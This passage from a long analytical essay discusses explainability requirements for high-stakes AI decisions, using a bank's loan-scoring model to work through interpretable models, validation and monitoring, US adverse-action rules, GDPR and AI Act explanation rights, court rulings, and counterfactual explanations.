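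Interpretable models are harder to build for images, sound and text, because a single pixel or letter means nothing by itself. Rudin points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow. These classifiers are nearly as accurate as the networks they derive from. But *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that many real problems have no adequate interpretable model. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

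Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but whose diagnoses can't be explained, and a physician who can explain every diagnosis but is wrong 15% of the time. They expect most people to hesitate to use the tool. Yet choosing the physician would mean 13 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, and an explanation seems unlikely to be worth that to the patients misdiagnosed. The case for requiring explainability from the design stage is most persuasive where it lowers accuracy by a percentage point or less, as in credit scoring.

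### Writing explainability into the specification

A rule that simply said "use an interpretable model" would be hard to apply. *No silver bullet*, a 2023 paper, points out that the term has no rigorous definition and argues that even interpretable models need explaining. Requirements engineers, who set down what software must do before others build it, instead specify what the system must enable someone to understand, and let that limit the choice of model.

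*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) proposed treating explainability like speed or security. These are non-functional requirements, which concern how well a system must do its job rather than what job it does. A bank that needs a fast system, for example, would specify that it must return a score within two seconds, and the supplier would choose hardware and software to meet that requirement. Köhl and colleagues hoped that explainability would eventually have a standard certification process.

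Their template, as Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, report it, has five blanks. A system must be explainable to a target group, in a context, with respect to some aspect of the thing that needs explaining. Suppose the bank begins with "the loan system shall be explainable". It might fill in the blanks like this:

| Blank | The bank's entry |
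|---|---|
| System | The scoring model together with the bank's cut-off |
| Target group | Refused applicants with no training in finance |
| Context | Reading the refusal letter at home, without help |
| Thing to be explained | The refusal |
| Aspect | Which input, income or debt, did most to cause it |

Each entry excludes something, so loan officers, who are a different group, need their own requirement. What the applicant could change also needs its own requirement, because it is a different aspect of the same refusal.

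The result is clearer but still not testable, because the bank hasn't defined "did most to cause". Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, offer a guideline for this step, based on earlier literature, interviews and a small survey of practitioners. Among other things, a requirement should:

- cover one thing only;
- state who acts, what triggers the action and what should result;
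- use measurable terms and avoid words such as "appropriate".

By that standard, Article 13 of the EU AI Act, under which deployers must be able to use outputs "appropriately", sets a goal that someone still has to turn into requirements.

Assume for now that the supplier will use a points table in which higher scores are better. The bank could then write: "When a score is below the cut-off, the refusal letter shall name the input, income or debt, on which the applicant fell furthest short of the maximum points." An acceptance test would have two parts, with thresholds that the bank has to choose for itself:

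1. **Is the letter true?** A tester runs 1,000 old applications that the model refuses and compares each letter with the points table. All 1,000 must name the correct input.
2. **Do people understand it?** Fifty people who resemble the bank's applicants each read one letter. At least 45 must correctly say which input counted most against the applicant.

The second threshold reflects a disagreement over what an explanation is. Under Köhl and colleagues' definition, an explanation must make any representative of the target group understand, so a letter would fail if it confused one reader. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) instead describes an explanation as contributing to understanding, which almost any letter would do. A bank has to choose a number between these extremes. Because the sample is small, a letter that only 80% of applicants understood would still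 pass this test about one time in twenty.

The test is also fairly easy, since a reader can pass by repeating a word from the letter. A stricter version would require the reader to say whether a given change in her income would change the decision.

Writing the requirement early affects the design. With a points table, the first part of the test is simple arithmetic. A neural network has no maximum points for income, so the bank would have to choose a method for dividing responsibility between the inputs, and different methods can give different answers for the same refusal. A supplier that sees the requirement before training can weigh that difficulty against any accuracy the network might add, while a supplier that sees it afterwards will be tempted to reword the requirement to suit its tool.

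*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) allows the explanation of a model to come from another program or a human expert, so a trained loan officer could satisfy a suitably worded requirement. But it also requires that someone or something can actually produce the explanation, not just that one exists in theory somewhere in the network's parameters.

Several proposals fit this work into a normal project. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (Chazette, Klünder and colleagues, 2022) recommends six activities, drawing on a review of 79 papers and interviews with 19 practitioners. Four of them, including analyses of who needs explanations and of trade-offs, come before anyone designs an explanation. *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) places checks called quality gates throughout a system's life and puts the one for explanations inside model development. For the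 bank, that would mean running the acceptance test before the supplier finishes the model.

People often can't say in advance what they need explained, which is a fair objection to setting explainability requirements at the design stage. In a Norwegian hospital, Sporsem and colleagues found that clinicians came to trust a tool once a simple graph let them check its predictions against their own assessments. Developers discovered this need by trying out prototypes. Early requirements will therefore need revising, which is some reason to begin with a readable model, since developers can use it to answer most of the questions that come up later.

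### Language models

Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her examples mostly involved tables of data, and some involved images. But large language models learn from text and can answer questions on almost any subject, and no interpretable model has comparable abilities. Her stronger mandate would not restrict these models where they have no interpretable equivalent.

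An explainability mandate could still restrict where companies use language models. If a bank asked a language model to decide on loans directly, a points table might well be as accurate, in which case the mandate would require the table. The bank could use the language model for something narrower, such as reading the monthly income off a payslip, and enter that figure in the table. An officer could check the figure against the payslip, and the decision would remain readable.

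Since 2025 several groups have tried to build language models whose design makes them easier to interpret. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) describes models that route their computation through a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept. In text classification, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones, and users could see which concepts led to each result. However, an ordinary network still decides whether each concept is present, so the explanation doesn't cover that step. To generate text, the models also needed a parallel layer of unnamed units.

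To make a model's calculations easier to follow, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most connections fixed at zero, so that each unit was linked to only a few others (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They could trace how a model did simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At a given size, removing more connections made the models easier to understand but less capable. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of active connections. Leading commercial models are thousands of times larger.

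In February 2026, the American start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a much larger model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company designed it so that users can trace a passage of output to named concepts and to training data. A bank could use this to see what kind of material an answer drew on, but a loan officer could not work through the calculation by hand, as she could with five lines of points.

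A design-stage rule for language models can reasonably require developers to specify, before training, what users must be able to trace and how they will test this, because features such as a concept layer or a link to the training data are much harder to add once the model is finished. For now, the rule can't reasonably require a fully readable model.

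## The case for relying on tests, documentation and monitoring

Some philosophers, doctors and policy researchers think developers should mainly have to show that a system works and keep a record of how they made it, even if no one can interpret the model. On this view, the bank could use a neural network to score loans without explaining individual scores, as long as it had good evidence that the scores predicted repayment and kept checking that they still did.

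### Judging a system by its results

The philosopher Alex John London compares opaque AI with medicines that work even though no one yet knows how. *"Just" accuracy?*, a reply to him, summarizes his argument that doctors can't always explain how or why a treatment works, and that this makes little difference to their practice or to what their patients are entitled to. London thinks accuracy, backed by empirical evidence, matters most in medical AI. One of his examples is lithium, which doctors prescribe even though neither they nor researchers can explain why it works (Chan, 2023, *Black-box assisted medical decisions*).

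*The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as a consistency argument: if trials are good enough evidence for a drug, similar evidence should be good enough for a model.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 article included in Oakden-Rayner's thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021). Their example is acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have taken for more than a century although researchers only partly understand how it works. Doctors trust it because many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues want developers to validate clinical AI on as many different populations as possible, and to show that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't bear more of the harm. They urge regulators to be cautious about making explanations a condition of clinical use.

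They object to giving doctors or patients explanations of single decisions, but they think explanations are very useful to developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases. For example, heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a result, revealed that a skin-cancer model relied more on surgical markings on the skin than on the lesions. So their position allows explanation methods at the testing stage, even if no patient sees the results.

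Ghassemi and colleagues also describe a health-care algorithm with a racial bias that nobody could have found by reading the algorithm, because the fault lay in the problem its developers had set it to solve. Researchers found the bias by comparing the algorithm's inputs and outputs with what happened to patients. An inherently interpretable model could have had the same fault, which is a problem for the design-stage view.

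Developers have to test thoroughly, however, and report more than an overall score, because a high score can hide problems. Oakden-Rayner and another group of colleagues evaluated a system that detects hip fractures in X-rays. On a standard measure of how reliably it ranks an X-ray with a fracture above one without, it scored 0.994 out of 1, compared with 0.969 for radiologists. But an audit found that it made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. Its balance between missed fractures and false alarms also shifted significantly on X-rays from a second hospital.

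The comparison with medicines is also weaker for loan models. A drug is the same substance ten years after its trial, and human bodies change slowly, but a loan model assesses new applicants in a different economy every year. Drug trials also measure whether patients get better, whereas a bank usually tests only whether its model predicts repayment. It can test this only on people it lent to, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

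### A lighter reading of Article 13

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that deployers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the European think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2025) argues that suppliers can generally meet this requirement by reporting what the system can and can't do.

Schnurr's argument depends on a distinction between broad and narrow interpretability. Broad interpretability means understanding how a system works in general, including what type of model it uses and where it tends to fail. Narrow interpretability means understanding why the system produced a particular output. Schnurr thinks general information about the system will usually be enough, because it can help people infer why it produced a particular output. The supplier's instructions would therefore describe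 the system's abilities and limits, its potential risks, and the circumstances that make it perform worse.

Suppliers would have to use an inherently interpretable model or post-hoc explanations only in fields named by guidelines or standards. Before naming a field, the drafters would need to check whether the methods work there, how much accuracy is lost by using them, and whether they reduce the risk in question. Schnurr adds that reporting the model's uncertainty about an output may sometimes protect people better than explaining the output. If the loan officer sees "540, give or take 60" and the cut-off is 560, she knows to look at the application again.

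This reading fits the wording of Article 13 fairly well, since most of the items on explanation apply only "where applicable". Schnurr also cites an interdisciplinary study by Panigutti and colleagues, which concluded that the Commission's original proposal for the Act did not require explainable-AI methods. The claim about inference is weaker. Suppose a loan officer knows that a network is right nine times in ten, and less often for self-employed people. This helps her judge how far to trust a score, but she still can't work out why one applicant scored 540.

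Schnurr also assumes that using interpretable models regularly reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues found no such reduction on FICO's credit data, so credit scoring looks like a good candidate for the stricter rule. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported Schnurr's project or gave input, though the paper presents its views as the author's own.

Anyone who relies on performance must also decide what level of performance is enough. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no figure. Schnurr proposes that a system should at least match the average person doing the same task, or the usual non-AI system if that does better than people. The bank's network would then have to match its loan officers, or the points table it replaced if that was more accurate. This standard works only where people can agree on the right answer. In recruitment, as Schnurr points out,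 it is unclear what would count as the right choice of candidate, so an accuracy figure means much less.

### What the records contain

A trial supports a drug only for the condition studied, so doctors need to know which condition that was. A bank using a lending model similarly needs to know which borrowers and kinds of loan the supplier tested it on. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a sheet like those supplied with electronic components, which give each component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Developers now also document models and whole systems, and keep logs of systems in use.

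| Record | Stage | What it records | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Design | Why and how someone collected the data, what they contain, and suitable uses | Whether a model trained on the data works |
| Model card | Testing | The model's type and version, intended use, test results and limits | How the model performs inside the bank's own process |
| System card | Release | The model together with the software and safeguards around it | What changes after publication |
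| Audit log | Deployment and monitoring | Inputs, scores and staff decisions, case by case | Why the model gave a score |

Datasheets include some probing questions about data that concern people. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists several, such as whether the dataset identifies groups by gender or race, and whether the information came from the people themselves or from a third party. The second answer might reveal that the supplier bought its loan records from a debt-collection agency, whose files would contain few borrowers who paid on time. The standard questions cover only some of what a security reviewer needs, and the paper proposes a few more.

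**Model cards** have spread widely, and *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has adopted them. Schnurr thinks a complete card could supply much of what Article 13 requires, including the system's purpose, its accuracy and relevant facts about its data. He says the cards do not usually focus mainly on risks, and suppliers will regularly have to add information on how the model performs for particular groups. Model cards also usually leave out what the deployer does with the output. If the bank raises its cut-off from 500 to 600, it will refuse many more people, but the supplier's model card will not change.

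A **system card**, as Schnurr uses the term, fills part of that gap by describing how the model fits into a larger system and what other processing affects the result. For the loan system, this might include a rule that treats a missing income figure as zero. Developers of general-purpose models also call the reports they publish at release system cards. Either kind goes out of date when the developer changes the system, so Schnurr recommends that each new version come with a list of changes, including any newly discovered risks.

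**Audit logs** are the only one of these records that covers individual applicants. A useful log for the bank would go beyond the AI Act's minimum and record the time, the model version, the input figures, the score, and whether the loan officer overruled it. An investigator could then run the same version on the same figures to confirm the score. However, if the bank received an incorrect income for the applicant, the log will contain that error.

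The supplier or the bank writes all of these records, so outsiders depend on their honesty and on how much they choose to publish. Little of the detail has to reach the public under *capAI* (2022), a procedure for checking systems against the draft AI Act. A company reviews its own work at five stages, from design to retirement, and sends a summary to the EU's public database. It restricts access to the full review, but may have to disclose it for a contract or a legal dispute. It can also give customers a scorecard covering the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

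### Monitoring the loan model

Good results before release don't always last. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals used to identify patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of admissions. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend setting alert thresholds at the start of a project and continuing to test after release. One method is "shadow mode", in which a system runs alongside the normal process but nobody acts on its output.

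For the bank, a common first check is whether the scores still look as they did in testing. Suppose that half the applicants in the supplier's test data had high scores, 30% had middling scores and 20% had low ones. A year later the bank finds 30% in the high band, 30% in the middle and 40% in the low band. The population stability index turns this shift into a single number:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

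Here ln is the natural logarithm.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × −0.511 = 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × 0.693 = 0.139 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | **0.241** |

The two factors always have the same sign, so a band adds to the total whether it grows or shrinks. Analysts usually treat a value below 0.10 as stable and one above 0.25 as an alarm. The loan model is about 0.01 short of the alarm level, yet the share of applicants with low scores has doubled from 20% to 40%. If the bank refuses everyone in the low band, its refusal rate has doubled too, so it would be unwise to wait for the value to pass 0.25.

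Small samples cause the opposite problem. If a branch scores only 20 applicants a week, chance alone will push the index above 0.10 in about one week in three.

The index shows how far the scores have moved, but not why. A recession may have reduced people's incomes, or an advertising campaign may have attracted borrowers with more debt. A software update may also have started putting monthly income in the field meant for annual income. In the first two cases the model may be scoring people correctly, while in the third the bank is refusing creditworthy people because of a bug. The bank could narrow the search by calculating the same index for income and debt separately. But a recession and the bug would both lower the recorded incomes, so someone would still have to compare the figures with applicants' payslips.

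A model can also get worse while the index stays at zero. If interest rates rise, people with the same income and debt will get the same scores as before, but more of them will miss payments. The bank can detect this only from repayment records, which take months or years to accumulate.

Schnurr expects deployers to notice many problems first, and wants suppliers to add what they learn from one deployer to the instructions for all of them. He also thinks good monitoring can reduce the burden of identifying every risk before release. That would save suppliers money, but the bank would wrongly refuse some applicants before anyone noticed the fault.

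### What test results leave out

A model can do well in tests for the wrong reasons, especially when the test data share the quirks of the training data. If doctors had marked most of the suspicious lesions in both the training and test photographs, the skin-cancer model could have scored highly by detecting ink. The FasterRisk points table assigns a lower risk to some applicants whose inquiry data are missing, which may be a similar fault. If so, it would improve the model's score on records from the same source, but a test on another lender's records might expose it.

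Defenders of the performance-first view can reply that this calls for better tests, and the hip-fracture audit supports that reply. But auditors can only test for differences between groups they have thought to compare. A bank that never compares self-employed applicants with employees may not discover that its model treats them differently.

The other main reply is that validation does not always give people the explanation they are owed. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the position of Ghassemi and colleagues the "Validation View" and argues that validation is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. Suppose an AI system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why it predicts better results from this treatment than from the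 alternatives, so she cannot easily weigh the recommendation against what matters to her. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some other decisions.

Chan would restrict doctors' use of black boxes to patients in desperate situations and to cases where the doctor can independently confirm the result. A loan officer can't confirm a prediction about repayment when she decides whether to lend.

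The argument from shared decisions applies only partly to lending, because the bank makes its decision alone. *“Just” accuracy?* is closer to the bank's case. It argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources, and the bank also decides who gets something that others are refused. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers decisions to withdraw treatment that doctors think won't help. It accepts that greater accuracy may make up for opacity, but warns that black boxes may be poorly suited to these decisions because a lack of transparency is already a major cause of disputes about them.

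*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) distinguishes trustworthy systems from accountable ones. A trustworthy system gives people good reason to accept its output as correct, while an accountable one lets them assign blame when the output is wrong. Test results mainly help with trustworthiness, and even there they can mislead a refused applicant. Suppose a bank tells her that its model is right 95% of the time. The model then makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 applications. If the bank refused 2,000 people and 400 of the mistakes were refusals, one refusal in five was wrong. She can't tell from either rate whether her own refusal was a mistake.

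An audit log can help a credit applicant more if the bank used a wrong figure, because she can contest that without knowing how the model works. If all the figures are correct but she suspects the model lowered her score because she is self-employed, the log won't show whether she is right. She would need either the reason for her score or separate test results for self-employed applicants.

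## The case for explaining decisions to the people affected

A refused loan applicant has to live with the bank's decision, even if the bank's model is right about almost everyone else. Many lawmakers and consumer advocates think the bank therefore owes her an explanation. An explanation lets her check the facts the bank used, argue that the decision was unfair, or work out what to change before she applies again. She may also be the only person able to spot an error, because the supplier's staff test the model on thousands of past loans and don't know, for example, that she paid off her car in March.

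### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required American lenders to give an applicant a written statement of specific reasons, or tell her how to get one, when they refuse her credit, close her account or decline to raise her credit limit. Lawyers call the statement an adverse-action notice.

Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, requires the notice to give the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, explained these rules in a circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). A lender can't simply write that the applicant's score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards. The lender must give factors it actually scored, and it can't omit an important factor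 because it looks odd. If the age of her car counted against her, the lender has to tell her, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

In ISO/IEC's terms, the notice must give a rationale and not just a justification, so a bank can't cite an applicant's debts if the real reason was her low income. However, the bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Income too low" would probably be enough, even if the notice doesn't say what income she would have needed.

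The CFPB cited court decisions and a Senate report in giving several purposes for the notices. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal have a reason not to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reason can correct mistakes or improve their credit. The notices could deter discrimination even if most applicants ignored them.

The circular's main point was that the same rules apply to AI. A lender could not use a model so complex that the lender was unable to give accurate reasons for a refusal, and failing to understand its own model was no defence. According to a footnote, lenders who used post-hoc explanations had to check that these were accurate, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. So although the duty to give reasons arises only after a refusal, it could stop a bank from buying a neural network at all.

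The CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* on 12 May 2025, according to NCLC's legal library. The agency revoked nearly 70 guidance documents that month and has dropped most of its enforcement actions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. But the circular only interpreted ECOA and Regulation B, which still require lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, including one based on AI. The withdrawal removed the regulator's explicit warning that an opaque model is no excuse, and lenders now have less reason to fear federal enforcement.

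The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. One of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) may make the notices less useful, though none of the three concerns them. That change removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral criterion that disadvantaged, for example, one ethnic group. An applicant who learns of such a criterion from a notice now has a weaker federal claim. Steptoe expects the legal risk to move to state enforcement and private lawsuits. Massachusetts, for instance, settled in 2025 with a student lender over practices that included using AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

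A CFPB circular in the Federal Register (2024) notes that a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires notices from anyone who acts on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers. A lender that relied on a credit score must also disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. An applicant may learn from the FasterRisk points table only that her external risk estimate was too low. If that estimate counts as a credit score, the lender would also have to tell her what lowered it.

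### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

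Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but doesn't create duties on its own.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They pointed out that legislators had considered putting the right in the binding text but left it in the recital. The phrase "the logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what organisations must tell people when they obtain their data.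 Usually no decision has been made at that point, so Wachter and colleagues concluded that the phrase covers only a general account of how the system works. On this reading, the bank could send every applicant the same paragraph saying that it considers income and debt.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and sufficient for her to use her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated from explaining the decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, someone who knows how it works and what the inputs were can work out why it gave a particular result. This is true of a points table but much less convincing for a neural network.

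### Who makes the decision

Courts had to settle who owed an explanation before they could settle what it must contain. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

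The German court hearing the case saw that she might not get an explanation from anyone. If the lender alone had made a decision, the agency would not have to explain the logic to her. The lender would have to, but it couldn't because it had never received the information.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm TLT reports that a poor score in this case led to a refusal "in almost all cases". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so organisations must comply even if nobody objects. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether the score had determined this refusal and, if so, whether an exception applied and SCHUFA had met its conditions (MediaLaws, *The Schufa ruling*).

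Suppose the supplier of the loan model runs it on its own computers and sends the bank only scores. If the bank refuses everyone below the cut-off, the supplier is probably in SCHUFA's position and must explain the logic to applicants. If the bank runs the model itself, the duty falls on the bank, and a supplier that never handles the applicant's data has no duty to her under these articles. A loan officer who really reconsiders each application could take the decision outside Article 22, but a bank whose officers uphold 98 of every 100 refusals would have trouble arguing that they really reconsider them.

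### What counts as an explanation

The Court addressed what the right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company claimed trade secrecy, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. The company had told her that its method gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

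The City of Vienna then refused to enforce the judgment, saying the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new. The customer went back to court. She had good reason to doubt what she had been told, since the score the company sent her indicated very good credit.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address or sex;
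- the mathematical formula;
- the value it gave her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person subject to an automated decision "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The Court based this largely on the person's right to contest the decision, which they can't use properly without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument eight years earlier.

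The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise, accessible and in plain language, and the company must give one even if the system is complex. A plausible explanation of the refusal would not meet this requirement if the system had reached its decision in a different way, so the European right, like the American notice, requires a rationale.

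Sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The expert's list would help a specialist check the company's arithmetic, but the Court wanted something the customer could use herself. A short points table with a sentence of guidance might well be enough, since the Court objected to complexity, not numbers. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

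The ruling gives her less help in checking whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false information. The Court replied that she can demand the credit profile actually used, and that the company must explain why the result differed from the one it sent her. The Court did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores. If she suspects the new explanation is also wrong, she will probably need an authority or a court to inspect the system for her.

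### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that this is incompatible with the GDPR, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a country can't decide the result in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a secret must now give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. Secrecy can justify withholding some of the information, but it shouldn't lead to withholding all of it.

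This takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in the outcome. An authority could let the loan model's supplier withhold its exact weights from the applicant and still use them to check that the bank's letter was true. But the Court did not say how to weigh protecting a secret against providing an explanation, so authorities in two countries could treat the same model differently. Authorities will also need staff or experts who can interpret the model.

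The procedure is slow for an individual. The Court's ruling came more than five years after the first judgment in the customer's favour, and it only sent her case back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a contract worth €10 a month.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR rights apply only when a decision is fully automated or a score almost entirely determines it. Article 86 of the AI Act, which has no such condition, will entitle people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. A loan applicant could use this right even if a loan officer weighed the score with other evidence and made the decision herself, though the right probably has no practical effect before December 2027.

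It has several limits:

- It covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and not those in critical infrastructure.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and EU or national law can restrict it.

The Act is also fairly vague about what the explanation must contain. The bank must explain the role of the AI system in its procedure and the main elements of the decision. It could say that the score was low and that the officer gave it a lot of weight. It must also say what made the score low if that is a "main element", but the Act doesn't define the term. A court could borrow the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since an applicant can hardly contest a low score without knowing what lowered it.

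### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EU governments seem to have shared some of that concern, because an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents them, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22 (EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

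A later draft, in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept a narrower change. Someone could now argue that automating a loan refusal isn't "necessary" for a contract if a loan officer could have made the decision. The draft would reject that argument. The change would affect when a bank may automate its decisions, but not what it must then explain.

People use access requests to get an explanation under Article 15, and the same draft would make it easier for organisations to refuse abusive ones. One of its examples of abuse is offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. A loan applicant who only asks why the bank refused her would not be affected, but if she wrote "reconsider my loan and I'll drop my request", the bank might try to treat the request as abusive. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports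 on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the package weakens the data-protection rights of all workers. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should reach its own in February, and that the two can negotiate only after that. The present articles and both rulings stand until they agree on a law.

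### Counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion about different data leading to a different result describes a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed these explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They thought these could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one, without anyone having to explain how the model works internally.

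Suppose the loan model uses this formula, with both amounts in thousands of euros:

score = 440 + 4 × income − 2 × debt

An applicant with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €10,000 scores 440 + 120 − 20 = 540. The cut-off is 560, so the bank refuses her. The bank could truthfully tell her that any of these changes would have been enough:

| Change | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | €35,000 | €10,000 | 560 |
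| No debt | €30,000 | €0 | 560 |
| Some of each | €32,500 | €5,000 | 560 |

Infinitely many other changes would also work, because any combination that adds 20 points is enough. The bank has to choose which to mention, and its choice affects what the applicant thinks went wrong, so if she reads only the first line, she will blame her salary.

The usual answer is to report the smallest change, but someone has to decide how to compare a change in income with a change in debt. In plain euros, €5,000 more income is a smaller change than €10,000 less debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell instead suggested dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people:

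distance = change in income / typical variation in income + change in debt / typical variation in debt

If incomes typically vary by €4,000 and debts by €10,000, the higher income is 5,000 / 4,000 = 1.25 units away and clearing the debt is 10,000 / 10,000 = 1 unit away, so the debt now looks like the problem. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and neither measure reflects how hard it would be for her to earn the extra income or repay the debt. Giving her two or three different counterfactuals would be more honest than calling one of them the explanation.

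Some counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make. If a model used age, the nearest change that would reverse the decision might be for the applicant to be ten years older. A bank could limit its letters to inputs that people can change, but this would hide information that some applicants need. An applicant can't act on "You would have got the contract if you were a man", but she could use it as strong evidence for a complaint. The best counterfactual therefore depends on whether the applicant wants to reapply or to challenge the decision.

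Even feasible advice can fail. A counterfactual changes some of the model's inputs and holds the rest fixed, but an applicant who takes a better-paid job may need to borrow for a car to get there, which adds to her debt. The counterfactual also applies only to the version of the model that refused her. She might spend two years clearing her debt and then find that the bank has raised its cut-off to 600.

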